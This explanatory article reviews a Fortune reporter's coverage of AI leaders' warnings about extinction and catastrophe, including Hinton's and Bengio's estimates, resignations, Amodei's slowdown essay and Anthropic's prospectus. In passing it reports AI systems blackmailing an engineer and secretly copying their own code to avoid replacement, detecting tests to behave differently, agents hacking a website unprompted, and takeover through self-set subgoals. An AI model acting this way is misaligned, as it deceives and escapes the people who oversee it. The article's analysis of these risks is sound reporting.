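# Beatrice Nolan's coverage of AI leaders' warnings about catastrophic and existential risk

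## Who is Beatrice Nolan, and what has Nolan written about AI risk?

Beatrice Nolan is a senior AI reporter in the London office of Fortune, an American business magazine. In August 2026, Fortune still listed Nolan as a "tech reporter". According to Fortune's author page, *Beatrice Nolan*, Nolan covers artificial intelligence and its effects on work, industry and culture, with a focus on major companies such as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Nolan has a degree in English from the University of York and reported on technology at Business Insider before moving to Fortune. Nolan also co-writes Fortune's Eye on AI newsletter and co-hosts its video podcast, Fortune AI Weekly, with the magazine's AI editor, Jeremy Kahn.

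Nolan's work includes articles about people who think advanced AI could kill enormous numbers of people, or everyone. Some are scientists who helped create the technology, and others run the companies that sell it or have resigned from them. The articles date from January 2025 to at least 28 November 2026, when *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) described the company's falling-out with the safety movement it came from.

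### The dangers and the people

In discussions of AI risk, a catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths, that need not end humanity. A pandemic that someone engineered with an AI model's help would count. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of humanity permanently losing control of its future. Headlines are an unreliable guide to which one a speaker means, and sometimes the speaker means neither. In November 2025, for example, Fortune ran an article by Nolan in which Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, called AI agents an "existential threat" to secure messaging, rather than to humanity.

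The other two terms describe how capable a system is. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a theoretical AI with humanlike ability across cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all of them. Fears of extinction are mostly about superintelligence, because people worry that they could neither outwit it nor switch it off. A much less capable system may be enough for someone who wants to misuse AI to cause a catastrophe.

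Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist who did much of the founding work on neural networks, the layered mathematical systems behind modern AI. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. Yoshua Bengio is a computer scientist at the University of Montreal. Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, and the press often calls them the "godfathers of AI". Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which he co-founded in 2021 after leaving OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

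Fortune had covered such warnings before Nolan arrived. It ran stories when Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers. At the end of that month the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and listed that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and Amodei signed it, as did Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis, who then led Google DeepMind. Fortune covered that too. By 2025 it was no longer much of a story that eminent people in AI feared a catastrophe, so a reporter needed something more, such as a resignation, a new estimate, or a company asking for limits on its own industry.

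### A small share of the work

The oldest article that Fortune lists under Nolan's name, from 14 January 2025, is about TikTok's denial that Elon Musk might buy it. Over the next ten days, Nolan wrote about scammers who posed as Brad Pitt and a payments company that accidentally sent some workers a picture of a duck when it announced layoffs. The first listed article on AI risk is from 28 January.

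By 5 December 2026, Fortune's list of Nolan's articles filled 26 pages at 15 articles a page, so Nolan had written between 376 and 390, or nearly four a week. Saved copies of the list from various dates show about 250 of the headlines. On a strict count, 13 of these, or about one in twenty, report a scientist's, company's or insider's warning of catastrophic or existential danger, or a response to such warnings. A looser count that included every story about misbehaving models and overdue safety reports might be three times as high. Headlines are a crude measure because editors often write them, and because an article on another subject, such as a share sale, can include a passage on extinction.

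The average also covers periods that differ widely. Of the 15 articles that Fortune lists for 12 to 23 May 2025, one is about an AI model that threatened an engineer to avoid being shut down. The others include Uber's shared rides, Apple's market value and a Coca-Cola advertisement with a made-up book. From early November 2025 to 6 January 2026, Fortune lists no headlines on the leaders' warnings. From 7 September to 1 October 2026, 11 of 15 articles dealt with AI safety or the politics around it. Nolan's beat had not changed much, but the companies on it had started to make this kind of news. OpenAI's AI agents had hacked other companies that summer, an Anthropic researcher had resigned in public, and Amodei had called for the race to slow down.

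### News reports and newsletters

Nolan has written about the warnings in two forms, and a reader should take them differently.

A news report covers what someone said or did, and the claims in it are that person's. The title often includes the attribution. Nolan (2025), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything*, reported that Huang, who heads Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, rejected Amodei's views. The title doesn't indicate whether Nolan rejects them too. Similarly, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported on an essay in which Amodei promised lasting access for outside evaluators, the independent groups that test AI models or examine a company's safety practices.

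Even when a view is attributed to someone, the choice of verb can change how readers understand it. Fortune wrote in that article's website headline that Amodei "calls to slow the race" toward superintelligence, but in the search-engine version that Anthropic was calling to "pace" AI development. Those are not obviously the same request, and readers who saw different headlines could form different ideas of what Amodei wanted.

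Fortune says its *Eye on AI* newsletter covers how AI is transforming business and affecting the wider economy and society, and it labels the editions "Newsletters" on its website. The newsletter's writer has more room to speak in the first person and say what matters. In the 7 April 2026 edition (Fortune, 2026), Kahn put three pieces of Anthropic news ahead of the latest drama at OpenAI with the words "I think, in the long-run", which would look odd in a news report.

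Nolan sometimes draws conclusions as well as reporting other people's views. In August 2026, Nolan (2026), in *AI lab's safety systems are falling behind*, discussed a new assessment of the leading laboratories and concluded, in the newsletter's own voice, that the industry is getting better at spotting dangerous behaviour but that it is "less clear that labs know how to stop it". A month later, Nolan (2026), in *As AI CEOs clash over regulation, a new culture war is brewing*, interpreted a dispute among executives about who should regulate AI as the start of a wider culture war, which the Trump administration and its allies were stoking. Others might dispute that interpretation.

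Nolan sometimes covers one subject in both forms. On 26 March 2026 Nolan revealed that Anthropic was testing an unreleased model, later known as Mythos, after the company had left details of it in an unsecured data store. Kahn credited Nolan with breaking that news. In a newsletter that Fortune lists under 10 April, Nolan asked what a model "too dangerous to release" meant for Anthropic's initial public offering, its first sale of shares to the public.

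None of this is opinion writing in Fortune's sense. The magazine has a separate label, "Commentary", for opinion articles.

### The articles on leaders' warnings

These are the 13 articles from the strict count, plus two that Fortune published on dates missing from the saved lists. Both articles dated 17 September 2026 are newsletters.

- 28 January 2025: *Another OpenAI researcher quits*, on a resignation and the race toward AGI.
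- 6 March 2025: *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm*, on a "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence.
- 4 April 2025: *Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI*, on a research paper that discusses existential threats.
- 28 April 2025: *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, on Hinton.
- 11 June 2025: *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says he disagrees*, on Huang's reply to Amodei.
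- 22 October 2025: *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*, on a public call to halt the pursuit of superintelligence.
- 17 April 2026: *Anthropic’s Mythos cybersecurity capabilities*, on Bengio's plea for international cooperation.
- 5 June 2026: *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself*, on the company's call for a global pause.
- 29 July 2026: *More than 1,200 AI workers*, on employees who wanted Washington's help with a plan for slowing down.
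- 9 September 2026: *Anthropic researcher resigns*, on the departure of Jacob Coxon.
- 12 September 2026: *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access*, on Amodei's essay.
- 17 September 2026: *As Anthropic heads towards a $2 trillion IPO*, on critics inside the company, and *As AI CEOs clash over regulation*, on the politics.
- 29 September 2026: *Anthropic’s leaked IPO prospectus*, on what the company planned to tell investors.
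- 28 November 2026: *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, on the company and its former allies.

The list is probably incomplete. The saved copies of Nolan's author page skip 24 May to 6 August 2025, 7 January to 12 February 2026, much of July 2026, 14 August to 6 September 2026, and nearly everything after 1 October 2026. They also skip several shorter stretches of 2025, including parts of March, May, September and October. Articles did appear in those periods, including the report on Huang and a Fortune newsletter of 29 October 2026 on "neoclouds", companies that rent out computing power for AI. So a month with no entry above is not evidence that Nolan ignored the subject.

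### Warnings that Nolan's colleagues covered

Other reporters wrote several of Fortune's most prominent stories about these same people, and it is easy to credit them to Nolan by mistake. Marco Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote the October 2025 story on Bengio, and Jason Ma wrote the September 2026 story on Hinton. When Amodei published a long essay on AI's catastrophic risks in January 2026, Kahn (2026) discussed it in the newsletter, in *At Davos, CEOs said AI isn’t coming for jobs as fast*. On the same day, Fortune published a separate article by Quiroz-Gutierrez on Amodei's forecast of a "country of geniuses in a data center". Nolan may have written about the essay as well, since those weeks fall in one of the gaps.

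Coverage of the quarrel between Amodei and Huang is similarly split. Nolan reported Huang's side in June 2025, and seven weeks later Lichtenberg (2025) reported Amodei's angry response in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*.

Other writers soon joined Nolan in covering Coxon's resignation and the response to it. Nolan reported the resignation on 9 September 2026. The next day Fortune republished an Associated Press story, *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), which has the same phrase in its title and could easily be mistaken for Nolan's article in a search. On 12 September, Gioino's *After a decade of failed bills and three years of resignations* (2026) reported that officials of both parties in Washington had begun to speak up. On 15 September, Kahn (2026) wrote in *Push for AI regulation mounts* that talk of existential risk had gone mainstream and that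 President Trump was resisting calls for a slowdown.

Nolan also shares bylines. For September 2026 alone, Fortune lists one article with Kahn on OpenAI's rogue agents and three with Emily Forlini, including one about effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with close ties to AI safety. The wording in joint articles could be either reporter's.

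## What warnings and probabilities did Nolan report from Hinton and Bengio?

### The tiger cub

On 26 April 2025 CBS broadcast an interview with Hinton, which Brook Silva-Braga had recorded in Toronto earlier that month. Two days later, in *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, Nolan (2025) reported two figures from it for the chance that AI systems become much smarter than people and then take control from them.

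Hinton put the probability of an AI takeover at "very likely more than 1% and very likely less than 99%" and added that "pretty much all the experts can agree on that". They may agree because the range is so wide. It covers estimates as different as 2% and 98%, and excludes only people who are nearly certain that a takeover will or won't happen.

Hinton's own estimate is "sort of 10% to 20%". He called it a "wild guess" and said he was in the unfortunate position of agreeing with Elon Musk. Nolan quoted the two figures separately and kept the words "wild guess". This guards fairly well against a hurried reader combining the figures and concluding that experts agree on 10% to 20%, which Hinton did not say.

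Both figures are probabilities of people losing control to AI, which they could survive, so neither is a probability of extinction. Neither figure has a deadline. CBS News, in *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*, wrote only that AI might "eventually" take over. The only timeframe in Nolan's article is for AGI, which Hinton thought could arrive in ten years or less. PPC Land, a marketing news site that ran longer extracts from the interview, attached the ten-year forecast to superintelligence instead. If that is right, Nolan's version understated what Hinton expected, because superintelligence would surpass people and AGI need only match them.

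Fortune's headline mentions the tiger cub but no number, and the two figures don't appear until the eighth and ninth paragraphs. TechSpot, a technology site, put the 10% to 20% in its headline. Fortune's choice seems better, since Hinton himself calls the figure a wild guess. Unlike the number, the tiger cub comparison also contains an argument. Hinton's point was that the owner of a tiger cub should worry unless they can be very sure it won't want to kill them when it grows up. On that view, uncertainty is already a reason to worry, and the burden of proof is on people who think AI is safe.

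Nolan reported that Hinton found AI agents scary and thought that companies' pursuit of profit made a takeover more likely, but the article doesn't explain how AI would turn on humans. Nolan left out two reasons Hinton gave in the interview, which PPC Land quoted: agents are more dangerous than chatbots "because they can do things in the world", and there are very few examples of a less intelligent thing controlling a much more intelligent one.

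Fortune published a fuller explanation 17 months later, by another reporter. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reported Hinton's example of an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system might conclude that the best method is to get rid of people. A really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live in a better world. But Hinton thought that even a benevolent superintelligence would often take control, because that is an effective way to get things done. The danger comes from subgoals, the intermediate aims that a system works out for itself to reach the goal people gave it.

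Nolan quoted no expert who disagreed with Hinton's interview. The only other scientist in the article is Bengio, who agrees with Hinton, and the hopeful passages on medicine and education also come from Hinton. Nolan left out two details that might have been worth a paragraph in a business magazine. Hinton's most concrete demand was that AI companies devote something "like a third" of their computing power to safety research, and when CBS News asked the companies how much they were devoting, none gave a number.

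### The same number for different events

Hinton has given roughly this probability for years, but for different outcomes. In 2023 he saw about a 10% chance that AI would have catastrophic consequences for humanity, and he raised the figure a year later, according to *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026) from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). In July 2025 he gave a 20% chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years, in an interview that Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025) summarises. At the end of that year, CNN's Jake Tapper cited to him a 10% to 20% chance that AI takes over the world, without a time frame, and Hinton agreed that it was "a very real fear". In June 2026, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in Fortune's *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings* that Hinton put the chance of human extinction within 30 years at 10% to 20%.

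In September 2026, Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that 10% seemed a reasonable enough estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone. He said that nobody knew how to calculate it, but that it would be silly to say 1%. The same Chinese site, 凤凰网, reported in *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026) that he had once expected any such disaster to be 30 to 50 years away and now thought it might be ten years away or less.

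These figures can't all come from the same estimate. If AI wiped people out, it would almost certainly have taken control from them first, so extinction should be no more likely than a takeover, and extinction within ten years should be less likely still. Hinton may have become much more worried since 2025, but he has also said that he isn't really forecasting. In October 2026, according to 凤凰网, he told the Guardian that he gives a number to convey that something extremely serious has a real chance of happening. If someone told you that a car had a 10% chance of rolling over, he said, you wouldn't get in. The 10% to 20% in Nolan's 2025 article is best read the same way, as a warning that the risk is far too high.

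Hinton doesn't always give a number. In November 2026, Kennedy (2026) reported in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* a warning in which Hinton used a nuclear accident as a comparison.

### Why 1% might be enough

Bengio told the Wall Street Journal that even a 1% chance of extinction, or of a lesser catastrophe such as the destruction of democracies, is "not acceptable" because the harm would be so great. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) quoted the interview in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*.

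In this argument, the expected harm is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts, on average, to 80 million deaths, roughly the death toll of the Second World War. With harm on that scale, the argument holds for any probability too high to ignore. Whether the right figure is 10% or 20% hardly matters, because either would justify a great deal of precaution.

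Hinton's uninformative range is still useful because its lower end is 1%, the level that Bengio calls unacceptable. If nearly all experts did agree that the chance of a takeover is above 1%, and a takeover would be as bad as Bengio's examples, the case for precaution would not depend on a better estimate.

The weakness in Bengio's argument is that it gives no basis for the 1% figure. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million would expect 8,000 deaths rather than 80 million, and could reasonably worry about other things first. The argument also doesn't settle which precaution to take. Slowing AI down has drawbacks, including any delay to medical treatments, and a 1% risk might justify compulsory safety tests but not a ban. In this interview Bengio wanted independent third parties to examine the companies' safety methods, a much milder demand than the one he signed three weeks later.

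### A halt, a ban or a prohibition?

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, published a statement with Hinton and Bengio among its first signatories. The demand is a single sentence. In the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, the signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", which nobody should lift until two conditions hold:

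- scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and
- there is "strong public buy-in".

Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI*, called the prohibition a "halt" in the headline, a "ban" in the opening sentence, and a "moratorium" in the passage on public opinion. The words are close in meaning, but a prohibition suggests a law, while a moratorium is usually temporary and a halt could be a decision that companies make for themselves. Nolan gave both conditions for ending the ban further down, but the opening sentence mentions only the safety condition, so a reader who stopped there would think that scientists alone could end it.

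Nolan's loose wording is understandable, because the people involved didn't agree on it either. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also used "ban", while the Center for AI Safety chose "moratorium". One signatory, writing in Asia Times, called the statement an "unequivocal call for a global ban". Another, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, insisted that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The institute included Russell's remark in its launch release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), which its website now dates to March 2026, but Nolan did not use it.

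More seriously, Nolan left out extinction. The paragraph that introduces the demand lists "even potential human extinction" among the concerns, and the launch release includes it too. Nolan listed economic displacement, disempowerment, national security and civil liberties, but never mentioned that anyone might die. The headline includes a warning that the technology "could surpass human control", but readers could take that for a much smaller problem.

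Nolan also didn't explain how superintelligence would do harm. In a quotation Nolan took from the release, Bengio named two routes, "misalignment or malicious use". Nolan didn't define misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend. Nolan wrote in one paragraph that there is no consensus on when or whether superintelligence will arrive, and that some people doubt current technology can get there. That is useful, but Nolan named none of the doubters. They disagreed about the forecast, and no one in the article argues against a prohibition.

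### Do 95% of Americans oppose a race?

The institute published a poll of US adults alongside the statement. Nolan reported that 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development, 64% thought superintelligence shouldn't be developed until it is provably safe and controllable, and 73% wanted robust regulation. Nolan also quoted the institute's president, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, as saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence".

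For *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults online and by text message between 29 September and 5 October 2025. It weighted the answers to match the population, and the margin of error was 2.2 percentage points. The firm defined "superhuman AI" for respondents as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks, and told them that proponents expected enormous benefits and critics warned of extreme risks.

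The 5% includes only people who wanted the technology developed "as quickly as possible", according to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The institute describes this choice as the "status quo of fast, unregulated development". The 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development, and 12% opposed strong regulation.

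Bryson Gillette's figures are enough to reconstruct most of the answers on superhuman AI. The 34%, 11% and 4% below come from subtraction.

| View of superhuman AI | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Never develop it | 30% |
| Develop it only after confirming that it is safe and controllable | about 34% |
| Views that the firm classed as ambiguous | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes | about 11% |
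| Develop it as quickly as possible | 5% |
| Not in any of these groups | about 4% |

Tegmark's 95% is everyone outside the fifth row, so it's true that about 95% did not ask for the fastest possible development. But that group includes people with mixed views or none, as well as the 11% who were content to leave superhuman AI to normal business, which is arguably how the race came about. The poll supports saying that 64% oppose a race, not 95%. That is still a large majority, and nearly half of them wanted superhuman AI never to be built, which Nolan's "until" obscures.

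Another result casts more doubt on the 5% figure. When the firm asked about approaches to AI development in general, 39% of the people who knew least about what AI can do supported "unrestricted development". That group was 15% of the sample, so its supporters of unrestricted development alone make up about 6% of adults. People evidently gave different answers to similar questions, as they often do on subjects they have rarely thought about.

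Nolan printed Tegmark's claim as a quotation, two sentences after the 64%, and left readers to notice the gap.

### Bengio and Mythos

Nolan's coverage of Bengio better explains how things could go wrong. In June 2025, Nolan (2025) reported in *AI godfather Yoshua Bengio says current AI models are showing dangerous behaviors* on LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio had started with $30 million from donors. Bengio feared loss of control and gave examples. In one test, Anthropic's Claude 4 chose to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. In another, a model secretly copied its code into a system for the same reason. Nolan added evidence that models can recognise tests and change their behaviour, which would make a deceptive model hard to catch. These findings don't prove that a takeover is coming, but they show how one could happen. Nolan quoted no critic of Bengio in that article either.

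In April 2026, Nolan interviewed Bengio about a different danger. Anthropic's new model, Mythos, had found thousands of software flaws that the software's makers didn't know about. Anthropic had given access only to a small group of American technology firms, so that they could fix the flaws before attackers had similar tools. In *Anthropic’s Mythos cybersecurity capabilities require urgent international cooperation* (Nolan, 2026), Bengio objected that "private individuals are deciding the fate of infrastructure for everyone else", and asked about all the companies and countries that had no access.

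Bengio feared cyberattacks and the power one company had gained over who could defend themselves. The interview is about people misusing models, except for his remark that there was no reason for AI to "limit itself to attacking U.S. infrastructure or U.S. citizens", which sounds like a machine choosing its own targets. Such misuse is a catastrophic risk at most, and Nolan did not present it as an existential one, although "AI Godfather" in the headline may have led some readers to expect that.

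Bengio wanted governments to create an agency to oversee the development and release of advanced AI, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for medicines. He also wanted them to place clearer obligations on AI companies not to harm other countries' critical infrastructure, and to reach an agreement with China. He thought Chinese models were about six months behind American ones, but this didn't reassure him because many of them are open, meaning anyone can download and modify them. Nolan explained that a company can build a filter into its model to refuse malicious requests, but users of an open model can remove it. She added that AI can search publicly available software code for weaknesses much faster than people can, so code that was once safer because many programmers could inspect it may become an easier target.

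Of the articles here, this one explains most clearly how the harm would happen. It also includes more sources, among them the Bank of England, which had pressed Anthropic to give British banks access, but they all share Bengio's concern. Nobody argues that a new agency would be too slow, or that the United States and China would never agree. Nolan could have found doubters. The newsletter Aventine interviewed Bengio on the related question of whether smaller powers could build advanced AI together. He called for international institutions, but another interviewee predicted that the partners would fight over who controlled the AI. Bengio acknowledged the difficulty and said that countries should try anyway.

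Nolan also didn't mention that Bengio's new research had made him more optimistic "by a big margin", as Goldman (2026) had reported in Fortune three months earlier in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*. The two reports are compatible, because a method for building AI that doesn't deceive people would do little to stop a hacker who has downloaded somebody else's model and removed its safeguards.

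## What did Nolan report from inside AI companies, and what did investors learn?

Nolan has reported warnings from Hinton and Bengio, who work outside the companies they criticise, and from people who built or tested the models and then resigned, as well as colleagues who agreed with them but stayed. By late 2026, such warnings also appeared in Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public.

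### Two resignations

Steven Adler worked on safety at OpenAI for four years and left in November 2024. He explained why on X in January 2025, and Nolan reported his resignation on 28 January. Adler called the race to AGI a "very risky gamble". He said no company knew how to align an advanced AI with people's intentions, and he thought racing made it less likely that anyone would find out in time. He argued that a careful company couldn't fix this alone, because rivals who cut corners would push it to hurry. His post made an argument about incentives. It described no incident and cited no document, so readers could assess it without taking his word for what happened inside OpenAI.

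Jacob Coxon's accusation was blunter. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Coxon had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and wrote in a post that "neither company is acting responsibly". He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's staff had but raced anyway because they believed no rival would be as responsible. Nolan dated the post to Monday, 7 September 2026, but the Associated Press story in Fortune dated it to Tuesday. The time encoded in the post's web address supports Tuesday evening, US time.

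Coxon told the news site Axios on Wednesday, 9 September, that he had spent only four months of the three years at Anthropic, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about what would come next: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." That is a weaker charge than the post suggests, though he may have meant that racing is itself irresponsible. As evidence of danger, he pointed to the summer's hacking incidents and to models that detect when people are testing them.

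Nolan's report came out before Axios published the interview, but a second article on 12 September repeated the three years without mentioning the four months. The Associated Press story had a worse headline, in which Coxon was alarmed "at what he saw in 3 years of working at the lab".

Coxon's warning cost him his Anthropic shares, because he left before the six months that employees must stay to own any. He told Mills that he still had shares in OpenAI.

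Nolan recognised that the unusual part of the story was the support for Coxon from people who had stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, wrote that Coxon was right and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger added that the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there and was speaking personally, said that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". The statements about methods are more informative than the percentage, because Hubinger and Marks work on these methods and can say what is missing, whereas nobody knows how to calculate the chance of extinction.

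Nolan compared Hubinger's figure with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by AI Impacts, a research group. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI causes extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question specified a loss of control over AI as the cause. The second figure is close to Hubinger's, as Nolan noted, but his estimate covers only ten years and the survey question had no deadline, so he was much more worried than the typical respondent. The survey answers are also inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause such an outcome and can't be likelier than all the ways combined.

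Neither company immediately responded to the Associated Press. Nolan reported that both had taken steps to pause training while they investigated the hacking incidents. The Associated Press described only a pause in some evaluations, which would not by itself stop a company from building models. OpenAI did continue building, and Nolan reported that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

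### Employees with shares to lose

Nolan returned to this dissent a week later in Term Sheet, Fortune's newsletter on deals. In *As Anthropic heads towards a $2 trillion IPO*, Nolan (2026) wrote that employees were predicting the death of all humans just as a share sale was about to make many of them rich. One of them, Drake Thomas, wrote "I would burn my equity to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1% better chance of survival. Nolan called the doomsday scenarios "very much up for debate" but concluded that the researchers seemed to believe in them. Coxon's departure is better evidence of that than Thomas's post, because the trade Thomas described was hypothetical.

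The newsletter also included the first investors in this story. SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, asked Anthropic to delay the sale. Anthropic had filed its confidential draft prospectus in June, before the hacking incidents, the extinction warnings and the proposals to slow down, so the group argued that investors could not properly price those risks. Nolan also gave the opposing argument, that a public company has to be more open and the scrutiny might make Anthropic safer, but named no one who held that view.

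OpenAI told Fortune that safety concerns had made this "an ill-advised moment to go public", in Altman's words. Nolan printed the explanation without comment, but had reported eight days earlier that OpenAI's timetable for going public was already slipping towards 2027. Safety may therefore not have been the only reason for the delay.

### What Amodei asked for

Between the resignation and the newsletter, on 12 September, Amodei published an essay that proposed slowing down. The plan in Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, has three steps:

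1. Every leading AI company gives a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess the training process as well as the finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult.
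3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side complies.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first. Amodei compared it to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff. The comparison makes the plan sound slightly stronger than it is, because a bank can't dismiss its regulator, while Anthropic chose its evaluators and made the promise voluntarily.

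Nolan reported the three steps accurately, but "permanent" access is stronger than anything in Amodei's summary of the commitment. "Ongoing" access has no fixed end, though it isn't guaranteed to last. Fortune's two headlines, one with "slow the race" and the other with "pace", are both defensible. "Pace" is Amodei's own word, but it could just mean keeping a steady speed. His boldest sentence is "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", so the "slow the race" headline is the plainer account of what he wanted. Neither headline includes his qualification that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress.

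Amodei gave two reasons for acting now. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that over the summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, without anyone asking them to. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

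That forecast is the most specific warning in the essay's opening argument, and Nolan left it out. She summarized the second reason as "a string of safety incidents" and described OpenAI's only as background, after quoting Hubinger on the death of all humans. A reader could easily conclude that Amodei based his argument on the risk of extinction. His example was a catastrophic risk rather than an existential one, and he gave a date by which readers could check his forecast.

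Nolan's article says that Amodei "has long cautioned about the pace of AI development", but it also misses how far he had moved. In January 2026 he thought it was essentially impossible to slow AI down, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back, according to *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026). Amodei's essay gives a further reason for the timing. He argued that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour, but that current models are good subjects for that research. He thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

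Altman and Musk welcomed the proposal. Nobody in Nolan's article criticises it, but others soon did. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial incentives make the dangers worse but questioned whether the industry should police itself, and pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race.

### What came of the promises

On 22 September Nolan and a colleague reported on new model releases. Anthropic released a more powerful version of its Opus model that week, ten days after the essay. Amodei had not offered to stop releasing models, but the release shows how little the one unilateral step constrained the company's products.

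Nolan's newsletter of 1 October covered the commitments AI companies had made to the White House. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), companies pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. This is looser than Amodei's first step, because a company could satisfy it by hiring an auditor who visits once a year. In the same update, dated 15 October, Anthropic announced that evaluators from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, were beginning to get much the same access as Anthropic's own staff.

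Nolan had reported in September that evaluators would be able to publish "without Anthropic's editorial control". *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks after METR's team got its access, explains that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers go faster. That is a reasonable worry for a company that wants the industry to slow down, but any company would say the same about its trade secrets. METR could disclose that the cuts had happened, but readers still have to take much of its reasoning on trust.

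An outside group found that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). Most of that year came before the essay, so the figure can't show whether Amodei's change of mind had any effect.

Later in November, Amodei (2026) used *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* to propose legislation that would include compulsory risk assessments, embedded evaluators and "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

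### From a withheld model to a prospectus

Safety had been affecting Anthropic's share sale since the spring. In the newsletter of 10 April, Nolan discussed the company's decision to keep Mythos from general release, which could count for or against it with investors. Anthropic earns less from a model it won't sell widely and still has to pay for computing. But investors who hear that a model is too dangerous to release also learn that the company can build something extraordinary, which is one reason sceptics treat such warnings as marketing.

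At the end of September, Reuters obtained Anthropic's prospectus. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth*, drew on the Reuters report and focused mostly on the company's finances. Anthropic's revenue had risen by 1,088% in 2025 to $4.6 billion, two customers accounted for nearly a quarter of it, and the company had committed to spend $518 billion on cloud services, computing and infrastructure. In a short section on extinction near the end, Nolan noted that the document referred to "existential risks to humanity".

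Nolan's figure for Anthropic's total loss needed more explanation. She wrote that the company was "burning cash" and had lost $42 billion in the year, then gave an operating loss of $8.06 billion in the next paragraph. An operating loss is what a company loses by running its business. Losses from other sources, here about $34 billion, are often accounting changes in the value of securities, which use no cash. An investor who took the $42 billion for cash spent would have badly misjudged the company.

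Anthropic filed the prospectus publicly on 26 October. In Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, the danger moved to the top of the story. The filing warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and acknowledges that people inside the company share the concern. Nolan explained the routes to harm better here than in most of the earlier articles:

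- Misaligned or self-preserving systems could do damage at scale without any human involvement.
- Models now write much of Anthropic's code and do a growing share of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to catch it.
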